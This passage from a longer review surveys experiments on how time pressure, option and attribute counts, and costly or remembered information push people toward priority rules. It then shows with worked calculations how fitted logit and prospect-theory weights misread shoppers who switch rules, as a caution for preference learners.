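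The experiments are limited as evidence about preferences because participants had to use the rule they were given, as in Bettman and colleagues' timing experiment. They also had to memorise an arbitrary order of importance, which differed from person to person. A parent who cares most about safety doesn't have to memorise that, and would probably find a priority rule easier than these participants did.

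Glöckner and Betsch (2008), in *Multiple-Reason Decision Making Based on Automatic Processing*, question whether weighing has to be slow. They argue that people seem to abandon it under time limits because Mouselab makes them open boxes one at a time. If so, the earlier experiments measured the limits of the mouse procedure rather than of people's thinking. Payne and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They estimated that moving between boxes takes less than a tenth of a second, so they thought people were limited mainly by how fast they could decide where to look. But their estimate covers only the movement, so people might still take in a table faster when they can see all of it at once.

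In the first of three experiments, Glöckner and Betsch showed people all the information openly, and in the second they used the standard Mouselab program with different time limits. They found that people could make choices matching the weighted additive rule "extremely quickly" when the display did not restrict their search. They report ruling out complex shortcuts and mere encoding of the cue pattern as explanations. They propose that people combine information automatically, without deliberate arithmetic, and model this process as a connectionist network in *Modeling option and strategy choices with connectionist networks* (2008).

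If Glöckner and Betsch are right, counting operations greatly overstates the effort of weighing when all the information is visible. The 35 seconds of multiplication in the gambling experiment would apply only to people who calculated step by step. A deadline would produce far fewer priority choices on a page that shows all the options in one table than on a website where people must click to see each rating.

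These experiments tested inferences from cues, though. Weighing one's own values may be harder if it involves deciding how much safety to give up. A person can also match the weighted additive rule's answer without adding anything up, so it matters how well the experiments ruled out other explanations.

### New preferences, new rules or more mistakes

Several studies have reported that people take more risks when they are hurried, while others have found no change or more caution. Olschewski and Rieskamp point out in *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking* (2021) that people can choose risky options more often without liking risk more. If people choose the riskier of two gambles 40% of the time and then start making more random mistakes, that share moves towards 50% even if their preferences stay the same.

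In one experiment, 43 current and former students chose between the same 120 pairs of gambles twice, once with 30 seconds per choice and once with two seconds. Two seconds was very little time, because people in a pretest had needed a median of 1.8 seconds just to say which of two certain amounts was larger. The share of riskier choices rose from 36% with 30 seconds to 40% with two, which taken alone would suggest that time pressure makes people more willing to take risks.

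The researchers then fitted a model that separates preference from error. In this model, a gamble's utility is

U = EV + β × SD

where EV is the average payoff, SD is how widely the payoffs spread around it, and β is the person's attitude to risk, which is negative for people who avoid risk. The probability of choosing gamble y over gamble x is

p(y) = Φ((U(y) − U(x)) ÷ θ)

where Φ converts the difference in utility into a probability between 0 and 1. A larger θ means more error, because the same difference in utility has less influence on the choice.

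Time pressure had no clear effect on β, but θ rose from 0.15 to 0.32. With that change, a higher-utility gamble that is chosen 84% of the time without time pressure is chosen only 68% of the time under pressure. According to the model, participants did not like risk any more under time pressure, but they chose less consistently.

To check for a change of rule, Olschewski and Rieskamp also fitted a mixture model in which each person either weighs the payoffs in this way or follows one of three priority rules. Each priority rule is lexicographic, comparing one pair of payoffs at a time and treating differences below a threshold as ties. The estimated share of people using a priority rule rose from 4% without time pressure to 23% with it, and the 95% interval for this effect excluded zero. Most people still seemed to be weighing the payoffs in under two seconds, which fits Glöckner and Betsch's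 findings because these gambles were fully visible.

A second experiment, with 60 psychology students, used more complex gambles with up to four outcomes. Each student's time limit was the 25th percentile of their response times in practice trials, which averaged 4.12 seconds across students. Again, the share of riskier choices rose (from 34% to 38%), error increased, and risk preference showed no clear change.

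Some pairs included a gamble that was worse than the other whatever the person's attitude to risk. Students chose the worse gamble more often under time pressure. Its share of choices rose from 3.3% to 9.7% when it was the riskier one, and from 16.8% to 22.5% when it was the safer one. A change in taste for risk cannot explain both increases, so the result supports the conclusion that time pressure increases error, without relying on the model's formula for utility.

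The estimated share of people using priority rules rose from 21% to 38% in this experiment, but the interval for the effect just included zero. Olschewski and Rieskamp therefore describe the evidence for a change of rule as limited. But the increase of 17 percentage points is close to the 19 points in the first experiment, so the second experiment looks more like weak support for the first than a failure to replicate it.

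In both experiments, the best-fitting priority rule compared the lowest payoffs first. Someone who uses this rule because they are in a hurry will seem to care above all about avoiding the worst outcome. A learner could easily mistake this for a lexical priority, even if the same person, given more time, would accept a slightly worse minimum for a much higher average payoff. Across the group, however, the extra error made people look slightly bolder.

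The division between error and change of rule also depends on the mixture model's assumption that each person uses a single rule for all choices in a condition. Olschewski and Rieskamp suggest that future work should look at changes from trial to trial. Someone who compares the lowest payoffs in a third of their hurried choices and uses a trade-off rule in the rest may well be classified as someone who always uses a trade-off rule but makes many mistakes. The 23% and 38% are therefore estimates of how many people mainly used a priority rule, and the share of hurried choices made with such a rule could be quite different.

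## What many options, many attributes and costly information do

People facing many options, many attributes or a price on information can still weigh everything if they are willing to put in the work or money, whereas a deadline forces some people to skip information. Payne (1982), in *Contingent Decision Behavior*, distinguishes the effects of such task conditions from context effects, which come from the values of the particular options, such as a ruinous loss.

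### Many options

In a classic experiment published in 1976, Payne asked people to choose a flat from sets of different sizes, recorded which facts they looked up and had them think aloud. With two flats, people searched in a way that fits a compensatory rule. With six or twelve, they quickly ruled out some flats after looking at little information. Nobody told the participants what made a flat good, so this was preferential choice.

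People given the larger sets eliminated most of the options by a simple test, which is the first stage of a common two-stage pattern. In the second stage, people weigh the few options that remain. Marketing researchers call these remaining options a consideration set.

Suppose the shopper faces forty products. By the counting conventions used earlier, the weighted additive rule takes 479 operations, including 120 multiplications. If the shopper instead identifies safety as the most important attribute, drops every product rated below 7 on it, and applies the weighted additive rule to the three that remain, the whole process takes 157 operations, only nine of which are multiplications. At 2.2 seconds per multiplication, this saves the shopper about four minutes of multiplication.

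The table shows the three products that pass, along with Product B from the earlier example, which doesn't.

| | Safety | Comfort | Price | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 7 | 3 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Product C | 9 | 2 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Product D | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6.6 |
| Product B (eliminated) | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6.8 |

The shopper buys D, although B has a slightly higher total. A learner who sees only the shortlist, for example from the pages a customer opens on a website, will find that no comfort or price rating makes up for a safety rating of 6. A shopper with a strict priority for safety would behave the same way, at least below the cutoff.

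But in the second stage, the shopper takes D over C, giving up a point of safety for four points of comfort and one of price, which someone with a lexical priority for safety would never do. This still doesn't show why the shopper used the cutoff. A rating of 7 may be the least they could accept, or a convenient number for narrowing down forty products. Offering them only A and B would help tell which is true. If 7 is a real requirement, they will take A, but if it was only a way to shorten the list, they will probably weigh the two and take B.

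It is less clear how strictly people eliminate options. In three experiments, Russo and Rosen recorded the eye movements of people choosing between six used cars. People mostly compared cars in pairs, and picked the pairs largely by what was convenient to look at next. They did not use these comparisons to eliminate one car after another. This is evidence against one kind of elimination, in which the loser of each comparison drops out. It doesn't rule out a quick cutoff on price or mileage before the comparisons begin, and six cars are much easier to keep in view than forty products.

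Elimination also has a drawback, which Payne points out: it doesn't necessarily rank the options, so if the chosen one turns out to be unavailable, the person may have to start again. This may discourage people from using it. Someone looking for a flat in a city where flats go within hours might therefore save effort by weighing from the beginning. Two people with equally long lists may use different rules because one expects to need a second choice.

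In a more recent experiment on the number of options, reported in *Procedural Decision-Making In The Face Of Complexity*, Arrieta and Nielsen (2024) asked 1,000 people to choose charities from 25 menus. One group saw two charities in each menu and the other saw six. Participants saw nine attributes of each charity, such as its area of work and its administrative costs, but not its name. The researchers then donated $1,000 according to one randomly drawn choice, which gave people some reason to choose the charity they wanted.

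Arrieta and Nielsen measured how well people could explain their choices, rather than tracking what they read. Without warning, they asked each participant to describe to a stranger how they had made their last five choices. The stranger then tried to guess those choices, and both earned a bonus if a randomly picked guess was right. Other strangers guessed without a description. A rule like "take the one with the lowest administrative costs" is easier to explain than a general impression, so a description should help more if the participant had been following a rule.

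The descriptions raised the accuracy of the guesses by 9.3 percentage points for menus of two and by 14.7 points for menus of six. Guessers chose between two charities in both conditions. The difference between the gains was not quite significant at the usual 5% level (p ≈ 0.06), but it was when the researchers excluded people they had interrupted early on (p ≈ 0.04). These figures cover only the menus on which participants disagreed most, where descriptions had the greatest potential to help. The share of people who said they had developed a shortcut rose from 32% to 41%.

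People thus seem to follow explicit rules more often when they have more options, though a rule that is easy to describe need not be a priority rule. Arrieta and Nielsen also fitted a choice model to each group and found that the two groups weighted the attributes differently, even though the small menus used the same charities. Larger menus may therefore change the values a learner infers.

### Many attributes

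With more attributes, each option takes longer to evaluate. Payne's 1976 experiment also varied the number of attributes, but it did not clearly show that people simplify more when there are more of them. Later studies gave mixed results. Many of these studies hid the information on boards, so considering more attributes also required more searching.

Pachur (2022) removed most of that search in *Strategy selection in decisions from givens*. His participants saw all the information on screen and judged which of two diamonds was more valuable. This was an inference task, although he gave no feedback. Each diamond had either four or eight attributes, such as size, colour and clarity, and a symbol showed whether the diamond was good or bad on each. The screen also showed how important each attribute was. Participants first practised the symbols until they made no mistakes, then judged 120 pairs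 at their own pace.

Pachur fitted a model to each person's choices and response times to infer which rule they had most likely used. Response times help because someone using take-the-best should answer quickly when the diamonds differ on the most important attribute, and more slowly when they have to check less important ones. The model also estimated how often people made execution errors, where they slipped in applying their rule and guessed.

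The first experiment had 80 participants, mostly students in Basel. The second had 160 participants in Berlin, who got more practice with the symbols and could take breaks. The remaining participants in each column seemed to be guessing.

| | Exp. 1, four attributes | Exp. 1, eight attributes | Exp. 2, four attributes | Exp. 2, eight attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used take-the-best | 12.5% | 45% | 1.25% | 10% |
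| Used a compensatory rule | 87.5% | 50% | 90% | 79% |
| Median response time | 4.5 s | 9.3 s | 4.4 s | 12.0 s |
| Errors, compensatory users | 8% | 19% | 8% | 29% |
| Errors, take-the-best users | 8% | 6% | 4% | 14% |

In both experiments, more people used take-the-best with eight attributes than with four. The top attribute's share of the total weight fell from 30% with four attributes to about 20% with eight, so ignoring the others made less sense, and the shift can't be due to the top attribute becoming more important. A learner who saw only the choices with eight attributes might have concluded that nearly half of the Basel participants cared about size above all else.

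The size of the shift is much less certain than its direction. It was 32.5 percentage points in Basel and about 9 in Berlin. Pachur suggests several reasons, including the breaks, the extra practice and the different participants. Another is that the Berlin pairs were worse at distinguishing the rules. In Basel, take-the-best and the compensatory rules gave different answers on all 120 eight-attribute pairs. In Berlin, take-the-best and the weighted additive rule disagreed on only 18, so the classification of most people there depended on their response times and only a few conflict trials.

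The response times qualify Glöckner and Betsch's claim that people can weigh visible information almost instantly. With four attributes, people who used a compensatory rule were about as fast as those who used take-the-best. Doubling the number of attributes to eight roughly tripled the time that people using a compensatory rule took. Pachur's explanation is that people can see at a glance how many items are in a group of up to about four, but have to count larger groups. This may be why weighing feels effortless on a short comparison chart but hard on a long one.

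Pachur also reviewed earlier experiments in which all the information was visible. The share of people using a priority rule ranged from 0% to 81% and tended to be higher when there were more attributes. In one of these studies, airport customs officers judged passengers from written profiles, and take-the-best described the judgements of almost two thirds of them better than a compensatory rule did. That study is closer to everyday work than the diamond study, but it too asked for judgements rather than the participants' own preferences.

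Evidence from preferential choice includes the health survey by Jiang and colleagues, in which people took more attributes into account when the options matched on some of them. Arrieta and Nielsen ran an experiment in which 1,508 people chose between lotteries with two, three or ten possible outcomes. Each extra outcome adds a payoff and a probability to consider, much as an extra attribute adds a rating. Participants could click buttons to see summary figures for each lottery, such as its average, lowest or highest payoff.

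| | Two outcomes | Three outcomes | Ten outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in guessing accuracy from the description (percentage points) | 2.5 | 4.6 | 12.0 |
| Said they had developed a shortcut | 18% | 30% | 37% |
| Last five choices all fit one summary figure | 44% | 43% | 35% |
| Chose a lottery that was clearly worse than the other | 19% | 35% | 48% |

As in the charity experiment, people with harder choices gave descriptions that were more useful to someone else. But they were no more likely to choose by a single figure, and if anything, fewer did so with ten outcomes. Complexity may therefore not always push people towards the lexicographic rule. They may instead follow several steps, such as ruling out lotteries with a very low minimum and then comparing averages.

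The decline doesn't show that priority rules became less common. One of the summary figures was the average payoff, which combines every payoff with its probability, so someone who always maximised it was using a compensatory rule. The count therefore includes both people who weighed everything and people who looked only at, say, the highest payoff. It also misses anyone who eliminated options by a cutoff, and with only five choices, some people could match one of the figures by luck.

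### Information that costs money

Most evidence on the effects of charging for information comes from inference tasks like the share experiment that Rieskamp reanalysed. In this kind of stock market game, participants pay to see cues about made-up companies, typically four per company. A person who follows take-the-best can stop buying cues as soon as one distinguishes the companies.

In 2000, Bröder found that the choices of about 65% of participants fitted take-the-best when cues were expensive, a much higher share than in other studies. He ran another experiment to check whether the price, rather than the feedback or seeing the cues one at a time, was the reason. But his participants could buy cues only in order of reliability, which probably made take-the-best easier to use.

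Newell and Shanks (2003) also found that people bought fewer cues when prices rose, but on average they still bought more than take-the-best requires. In another experiment, which Newell and Shanks ran with Weston, 38% of participants kept paying for a useless cue, perhaps because they felt safer with more information. A high price for information therefore doesn't reliably produce a strict priority rule.

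People might also buy less information because they dislike paying, even when it would earn them more than it costs. Bröder and his colleagues tested for this by keeping the price the same and changing how much accurate choices paid, so that the extra cues were worth buying in some versions of the game but not in others. Across 11 conditions, more people used take-the-best when it paid better compared with a weighted additive rule (a correlation of 0.83). Most people had therefore worked out, at least roughly, which rule suited the game, but a considerable minority in every condition had not.

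A preference learner faces the same confound whenever information about the options costs money. A house buyer who must pay for a survey of each property may choose on location alone and never learn which houses are damp. If surveys were free, the same buyer might turn down the house in the best location because it is damp. None of these stock market experiments measured people's own preferences, so we can only extrapolate from them to how much charging for information changes real purchases.

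### Information that people have to remember

Information can take effort to use even when it is free, because people may have to recall it. Pachur describes an inference experiment by Bröder and Schiffer in which some participants had memorised the attributes beforehand and others saw them on screen. Of those who worked from memory, 44% used take-the-best, compared with 20% of those who saw the attributes on screen.

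Bröder and Schiffer later tried to find out why choosing from memory is different. In a made-up criminal case, participants recalled details about suspects, such as their clothing, and judged which of two was more likely to be guilty. More of them used take-the-best when they had to do a demanding second task at the same time, as the effort account predicts.

In the stock market game, where people could see the cues on screen, a second task had the opposite effect. Take-the-best paid slightly better in this version, and 60% of participants used it when they could concentrate. Only 26% did when they also had to count the nines in a stream of digits, and most of these distracted participants used compensatory rules. They evidently could still combine a few visible cues, but they were worse at noticing that they didn't need to. Choosing a rule may take more attention than applying it when the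 problem is simple.

This makes it hard to predict how a distracted person will choose. Someone picking a restaurant from memory while driving may think only of the food, but someone glancing at a short comparison table while on the phone may weigh every attribute out of habit.

*Complexity and Procedural Choice* gives another example of the burden of memory. In this economic experiment, participants played simple bandit tasks, in which a person repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results. The best way to play required them to keep track of a moderate number of past events. Most people used simpler rules that required less memory and often earned less. When the computer tracked and organised the events for them, people gave up the simple rules and played the best one. This is unusually clear evidence that people can abandon a simple rule as soon as someone removes the mental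 work, although the experiment did not test priority rules and its tasks had a right answer.

### Rules or noise

Complexity, like a deadline, may make people less precise without making them change rules. Oprea and Woodford (2026), in *Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise*, review models in which the brain represents quantities inexactly and compensates in sensible ways that lead to biases. The brain must also ration its attention, so the biases can grow or shrink with features of the situation that should not matter.

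*Complexity and Time* (2025) applies this idea to choices about money. People tend to demand much more per month for a short wait than for a long one, which economists often read as a taste for immediate rewards. In the experiments, this pattern was stronger among people whose choices were inconsistent or who were unsure of their answers, and it grew when the researchers made the problems more complex. So a difficult choice can exaggerate what looks like a deep preference, even if people aren't using a priority rule.

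Arrieta and Nielsen's results are hard to explain by noise alone. If complexity had only made people more erratic, reading their descriptions should have helped strangers less with the complex lotteries, but it helped more. People also chose clearly worse lotteries more often, so errors did increase. Arrieta and Nielsen suggest that their participants had an unusually good reason to develop a rule, because they knew they would face 25 choices of the same kind. In experiments that mix easy and hard problems, people may not develop one, and complexity may mainly increase errors.

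Arrieta and Nielsen (2025), in *Procedural Decision-Making in Response to Complexity*, registered a direct test of part of this question. In their design, 2,000 new participants apply a description of how someone else chose to both simple and complex lotteries, some of which appear twice. If the same description leads to less consistent choices on the complex lotteries, complexity also makes a rule harder to carry out. A further design compares lotteries with 3 outcomes to lotteries with 13, and lotteries with 11 to lotteries with 21, so that every participant uses the description on lotteries somewhat different from the original ones. This should separate the effect of complexity from the effect of applying a rule to an unfamiliar kind of lottery.

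In contrast to the noise models, *A Random Rule Model* (Seror, 2026) treats choices as the result of switching among a few simple rules. How often a person uses each rule depends on the situation.

### People who don't change rules

Task conditions can mislead a learner only about people who respond to them. Pachur's experiments put each person in only one condition, so they don't show directly how many would have kept the same rule. But if the groups were alike, the percentages give a minimum. In Basel, 87.5% used a compensatory rule with four attributes and 50% did so with eight, so at least 37.5% would have used one in both cases. The same calculation gives at least 69% in Berlin. About a third of people in Basel, and about a tenth in Berlin, would have moved to take-the-best.

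These groups are small, so the limits are imprecise. They still suggest that many people keep weighing even when it takes two or three times as long, and that the share who switch depends a lot on the details of the experiment.

Habit also keeps people on one rule, as Rieskamp's learning model predicts. In one of Bröder and Schiffer's experiments, the payoffs in the stock market game changed after 80 choices to favour a different rule. Most participants carried on as before, and a hint about the change made little difference. People who had been weighing all the cues adapted more slowly than those using take-the-best. Either habit can therefore hide a change in conditions.

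Bröder tested 15 personality traits that could plausibly predict which rule a person prefers, and none did. But people with slightly higher intelligence scores were more likely to use take-the-best in games where it worked well. It was unclear whether a person who favours one rule in one experiment would favour it in other tasks.

If someone puts safety first whether choosing between two products or among forty, a learner can rule out the length of the list as the cause, but not an old routine.

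## How a fitted utility model misreads a person who switches rules

Preference learners commonly assume that a person weighs every consideration in every choice, and they find the weights that best explain the choices. If the person sometimes uses a priority rule, the choices made with that rule also change the fitted weights. The choice between products A and B shows how large the error can be.

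### One shopper, several safety weights

The shopper's weights stay at 0.5 for safety, 0.3 for comfort and 0.2 for price throughout. Suppose the shopper makes a mistake on 10% of choices, whichever rule they use. They then choose A 10% of the time under the weighted additive rule, which favours B, and 90% of the time under the lexicographic rule, which favours A. With plenty of time, they use the lexicographic rule on 20% of trials, and in a hurry they use it on 80%. Their share of choices for A is

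unhurried: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

hurried: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The learner fits a logit model, a standard utility model for choices. In this model,

P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−λ(V(A) − V(B))))

where V is an option's weighted total and λ is how strongly a difference in totals affects the choice. A low λ means a lot of noise. A's true total is 2 points lower than B's, so a shopper who always weighs everything and chooses A 10% of the time has a λ of about 1.10.

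To keep the calculation simple, suppose the learner already knows λ and the weights for comfort and price, and only has to find the safety weight, w. A is one point safer than B but five points worse on both comfort and price, which costs it 2.5 points. The difference in totals is therefore w − 2.5, and rearranging the formula gives

w = 2.5 + ln(P(A) ÷ P(B)) ÷ 1.10

| Choices the learner sees | Share choosing A | Implied safety weight | Comfort points that one point of safety seems to be worth |
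|---|---|---|---|
| Always the additive rule | 10% | 0.50 | 1.7 |
| Unhurried | 26% | 1.55 | 5.2 |
| Equal numbers of both | 50% | 2.50 | 8.3 |
| Hurried | 74% | 3.45 | 11.5 |

In the hurried choices, one point of safety seems to be worth more than the whole ten-point comfort scale, although the shopper would trade it for two points of comfort. With 1,000 hurried choices, the 95% interval for the estimated safety weight would run from about 3.3 to 3.6, a narrow range around a value seven times too high. Discarding the hurried choices doesn't solve the problem, because a shortcut on one trial in five is enough to triple the estimated weight.

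The shopper picks B about three times out of four when unhurried, and A about three times out of four when hurried. If the learner pools equal numbers of hurried and unhurried choices, A and B appear to have the same total, as if the shopper had no preference between them.

Johnson, Hardie and colleagues (2006), in *Observing Unobserved Heterogeneity*, express the problem by adding a term to the utility formula:

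v = β′x + ξ

Here β′x is the weighted total, and ξ is the distortion that arises when the person uses another rule. For the shopper, ξ adds about 1.05 points to A's advantage over B in unhurried choices and 2.95 points in hurried ones. The logit model has no ξ term, so in this example the whole distortion ends up in the safety weight. An analyst can treat ξ as extra random error, even though for this pair it always favours the safer product. Johnson and colleagues add that a more flexible error term would not show which rules people were using.

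### Noise that looks like a change in weights

In practice, the learner doesn't know λ. A logit model contains only the product of λ and each weight, so doubling every weight and halving λ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

*Formal Choice Models of Informal Choices* (Louviere and Meyer, 2012) shows how this confuses comparisons between people. Suppose an erratic buyer gives quality a weight of 1.5 and has a λ of 0.6, while a consistent buyer gives quality a weight of 0.5 and has a λ of 1.9. The fitted quality weights, each the product of the buyer's weight and λ, are 0.90 and 0.95. The two buyers seem to care about quality almost equally, but the erratic buyer cares three times as much.

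They also report results from Louviere and Eagle, who fitted a separate model to each person's choices. In experiments on flights and pizzas, people whose choices were explained less well by their model had price weights closer to zero. Differences in how well the models explained people's choices accounted for 22% of the variation between people in the weight on air fares and 21% in the weight on pizza prices. Some of this relationship may come from the method, because the choices of a person who doesn't care about price or anything else on offer will also be hard to explain.

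The same confusion can arise when one person's noise changes. Suppose the shopper always weighs everything, but hurrying raises their error rate from 10% to 26%. They now choose A 26% of the time, and a learner who assumes the noise is unchanged estimates a safety weight of 1.55, the same as for the unhurried shopper who switched rules.

In a second pair, Product E scores 9 on safety, 5 on comfort and 5 on price, and Product F scores 4, 6 and 6, so their true totals are 7 and 5. With 26% errors, the shopper chooses E 74% of the time instead of 90%. From this pair alone, the learner would conclude that the safety weight had fallen to 0.29. With both pairs, the learner can also estimate λ. If the comfort and price weights stay in their 3:2 proportion, the fit correctly values one point of safety the same as one point of comfort plus one point of price.

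Estimating the noise does not remove the effect of switching rules. Both rules favour E, so the shopper who switches chooses E 90% of the time whether hurried or not. Fitted to the unhurried choices from both pairs, the model makes one point of safety worth 1.6 points on both other attributes, which is wrong but looks reasonable. Fitted to the hurried choices, it gives comfort and price a negative weight, as if the shopper preferred uncomfortable and expensive products, which would at least warn the learner that something was wrong. The weight is negative because the lexicographic rule ignores the size of the safety gap, whereas a logit model predicts that E's five-point lead in safety will make the choice far more certain than A's one-point lead. The model can fit the data only by making A's poor ratings count in its favour.

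### Rules that look like tastes

Suppose the learner has choices between A and B from a thousand shoppers who all have the same weights, and half of them are always in a hurry. A model that fits a separate safety weight for each person would estimate about 1.55 for the unhurried shoppers and about 3.45 for the hurried ones. A retailer might call the second group safety-conscious and sell them expensive safety features, although they value safety no more than the first group and mostly need a shorter queue.

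Louviere and Meyer simulated a more varied population of 15 customers with fixed rules for accepting or rejecting pizzas, such as saying yes if the price is low and the crust is thin. Each customer judged the same 16 pizzas. A single logit model for everyone matched the share of customers accepting each pizza fairly well (r² = 0.73), and most of its weights were significant and had sensible signs. But its errors were related to the pizzas' features, which should not happen if the model is correct. Louviere and Meyer expect an audience to attribute these errors to differences in taste, although the customers differed in their rules.

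The simulation doesn't completely separate the two, because some customers required a thin crust and others a thick one, which is a difference in taste. But it does show that a good fit and plausible weights are weak evidence that people weighed the attributes.

*Choice Task Complexity and Decision Strategy Selection* (Swait and Adamowicz, 1997) also provides evidence from real respondents, 280 people who each made up to 16 choices between frozen orange juices. The model allowed three sets of weights, and the probability of each set depended on how complex the current choice was and how much complexity the person had already dealt with. At the start, the most likely set used nearly all the attributes. As the survey went on, a set dominated by brand and sweetness became more likely. An analyst who ignored the order of the questions could have mistaken these sets for three types of customer.

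Swait and Adamowicz interpret the change as a move to simpler rules, but some of the weights don't fit this. In the set of weights that used the most attributes, people preferred sweetened juice for two of the four brands, while in the simpler set they strongly preferred unsweetened juice for all four. A tired person who pays attention only to sweetness should still want the kind of juice they wanted before. The model didn't allow for lasting differences between people, so some differences in taste may have ended up in the sets meant to represent rules.

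### Trades larger than any in the data

In the learner's data, the shopper gave up five points of comfort and price for one point of safety. The fitted weights also give predictions for choices far outside this range, where the distortion can be much worse.

Suppose one product scores 10 on safety and 0 on everything else, and another scores 5 on safety and 10 on everything else. By the shopper's true weights, the totals are 5 and 7.5, so the second product is better. With the unhurried safety weight of 1.55, the totals are about 15.5 and 12.7, and the model predicts that the shopper will choose the first product 95% of the time. With the hurried weight, the predicted probability is almost 100%.

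The hurried weight can also produce the opposite error. If a product is a tenth of a point safer than its rival but ten points worse on both other attributes, the model predicts that a hurried shopper will choose it less than 1% of the time. The shopper actually chooses it 74% of the time, because the lexicographic rule still favours it. The learner therefore overestimates what the shopper would sacrifice for a large gain in safety and underestimates how often they will choose a product for a tiny gain when hurried.

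### A real priority that looks like a willingness to trade

A learner can make the opposite mistake with someone who gives safety lexical priority. If this person never made errors, no finite safety weight would fit their choices perfectly, and the estimate would keep growing as the learner tried to improve the fit. With a 10% error rate, they choose A 90% of the time, which gives a safety weight of 4.5 in the earlier calculation. Even this very large weight implies that the person would accept a product one point less safe if it were more than nine points better on both comfort and price, when in fact they would refuse it.

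They may make more mistakes in a hurry. If they choose B by accident 26% of the time, the implied weight falls to 3.45, the same weight the learner found for the hurried shopper who was willing to trade. No number of choices between A and B can distinguish these two people, and a service that used this weight to buy for both would be wrong about both.

When hurried, this person may also count advantages, which was sometimes the faster rule in Bobadilla-Suarez and Love's experiments. Suppose they count advantages in 40% of hurried choices and decide on safety in the rest, again with 10% errors. They then choose A 58% of the time, which implies a weight of about 2.8. One point of safety now seems worth less than six points on both other attributes, although the person's values rule out any such trade.

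### Traces of rules in real estimates

These calculations assume that the learner's model is wrong in a particular way. Johnson and Meyer (1984), in *Compensatory Choice Models of Noncompensatory Processes*, had people choose apartments from sets of different sizes and compared a fitted logit model with what participants reported about their thinking. The weights changed with the size of the set, as Johnson and Meyer had expected if people were changing rules. Pachur, Suter and Hertwig (2017), in *How the twain can meet*, describe the weights as becoming more polarised, as they should when people move from weighing to elimination.

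Johnson and Meyer had also expected the model to predict less accurately when people used noncompensatory rules, but the results did not support this. Accuracy may have dropped without the study detecting it, but the result suggests that a learner cannot rely on poor predictions to show that the weights are wrong.

Cutoffs can leave a different trace, which Louviere and Meyer derive. Suppose a person accepts a product only if it passes a cutoff on safety and another on comfort, and that both cutoffs vary independently from moment to moment, anywhere between 0 and 10 with equal probability. The probability of accepting the product is then

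P(accept) = (safety ÷ 10) × (comfort ÷ 10)

An extra point of safety raises this probability by 9 percentage points if comfort is 9, but by only 1 percentage point if comfort is 1. Safety makes little difference when comfort is low because the person will probably reject the product anyway. But a learner who fits a model with an interaction between safety and comfort may conclude that the person values safety more in comfortable products.

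Pachur and colleagues looked for similar traces in choices between gambles. They used cumulative prospect theory, a utility model by Tversky and Kahneman in which people transform payoffs and probabilities before combining them. The version they fitted turns a probability p into a weight

w(p) = δp^γ ÷ (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

Here γ measures how sensitive the person is to differences in probability, and a higher δ raises all the weights, which makes the person more willing to take risks. When γ and δ are both 1, the weight equals the probability. If γ falls to 0.2, a 10% chance gets a weight of 0.39 and a 90% chance gets 0.61, so the weights differ much less than the probabilities do.

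One study simulated people who followed one of five simple rules on 180 pairs of gambles, then fitted a utility model to their choices. The model usually matched more than 70% of the choices, with a range of 57% to 95%. One of the rules, minimax, ignores probabilities and picks the gamble with the better worst outcome. Fitting the model to minimax choices gave a very low γ, the parameter for sensitivity to probability. An analyst seeing only this estimate might conclude that the person had a distorted sense of probability.

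The parameters also changed when only the gambles changed. One of the rules compares the worst outcomes first and looks at their probabilities only if the outcomes are too close. γ rose as the researchers increased the share of gamble pairs whose worst outcomes were close. Another rule compares only each gamble's most likely outcome. When the researchers made large payoffs less likely than small ones, as they often are in real life, δ for gains fell from 1.72 to 0.27. The simulated person seemed to have become very averse to risk but was still using the same rule.

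They then tested 80 students in Basel, who first stated how much they would pay to avoid side effects such as insomnia and memory loss. The students then chose between medicines that might cause these side effects, and between gambles that might lose them the amounts they had stated. All the choices were hypothetical.

| | Money | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to probability (γ) | 0.44 | 0.32 |
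| Height of the weights (δ) | 1.54 | 4.53 |
| Students whose choices best fit expected value | 91.3% | 51.3% |
| Students whose choices best fit minimax | 5.0% | 36.3% |

For medicines, students whose choices best fitted expected value, a compensatory rule, had an average γ of 0.46, about the same as the whole group's for money, while those whose choices best fitted minimax had an average of 0.21. Much of the apparent loss of sensitivity to probability therefore seems to come from students who switched to ignoring probabilities. But δ was also much higher for medicines among the students who best fitted expected value (3.65), so a change of rule probably doesn't explain the whole difference between medicines and money. Side effects may also be worse in ways that the stated amounts did not reflect.

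The rule may still be hard to identify from the parameters alone. When Pachur and colleagues added errors to 5% of the simulated minimax choices, they identified the rule from its typical parameters 90% of the time. With 8.3% errors, this fell to 36%. When they compared the choices directly with each rule's predictions, they identified the rule every time, even with errors in a third of the choices. This is a good reason to use models that treat the rule as an unknown. However, each simulated person used the same rule throughout, which makes the rule easier to identify than it would be for a shopper who switches.

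### When the distortion does no harm

A wrong model can still predict well while conditions stay the same. If the shop stays crowded and keeps selling A and B, the hurried weight of 3.45 correctly predicts that shoppers like this one will take A 74% of the time. If customers are hurried half the time, the pooled weight correctly predicts that A will make up 50% of total sales. But if the shop opens more tills and the queues disappear, A's share will fall to 26%.

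The rule also matters less when the options seldom force a trade-off. Louviere and Meyer cite Dawes and Corrigan's result that linear models imitate many priority rules well, as long as more of an attribute is always better (or always worse) and the options are not all strict trade-offs. When the safer product is also more comfortable, both rules pick it. If that is usually the case, a learner can predict most purchases without knowing the rule, but those purchases contain little information about what the person would give up for safety.

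Some shortcuts barely distort the fitted weights, as when Atun and colleagues simulated people who looked at one randomly selected attribute per choice. The distortion is much greater when the person always starts with the same attribute.

Predictions are riskier when conditions change. According to *Complexity effects in choice experiments-based models* (2012), the complexity of a choice and the time a person takes affect the amount of error, the rule and the fitted values. A firm therefore cannot safely use weights from a simple survey to predict sales from a crowded shelf without adjusting for complexity. Louviere and Meyer similarly argue that forecasts remain accurate only if the noise stays the same, or is at least unrelated to whatever else changes.

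A purchasing service also needs more than accurate predictions, because with predictions alone it would copy the shopper's hurried choice of A even when it has time to compare all the ratings.

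## Estimating which rule was used on each trial

To avoid copying a shopper's shortcuts, a purchasing service has to identify which choices used them. It can't observe the rule behind a choice, but it can calculate how likely each rule is to have produced that choice.

### From a choice to the probability of a rule

In a mixture model, each choice comes from one of several rules. The probability of a choice is the probability of using each rule times the probability of the choice under that rule, added up over the rules:

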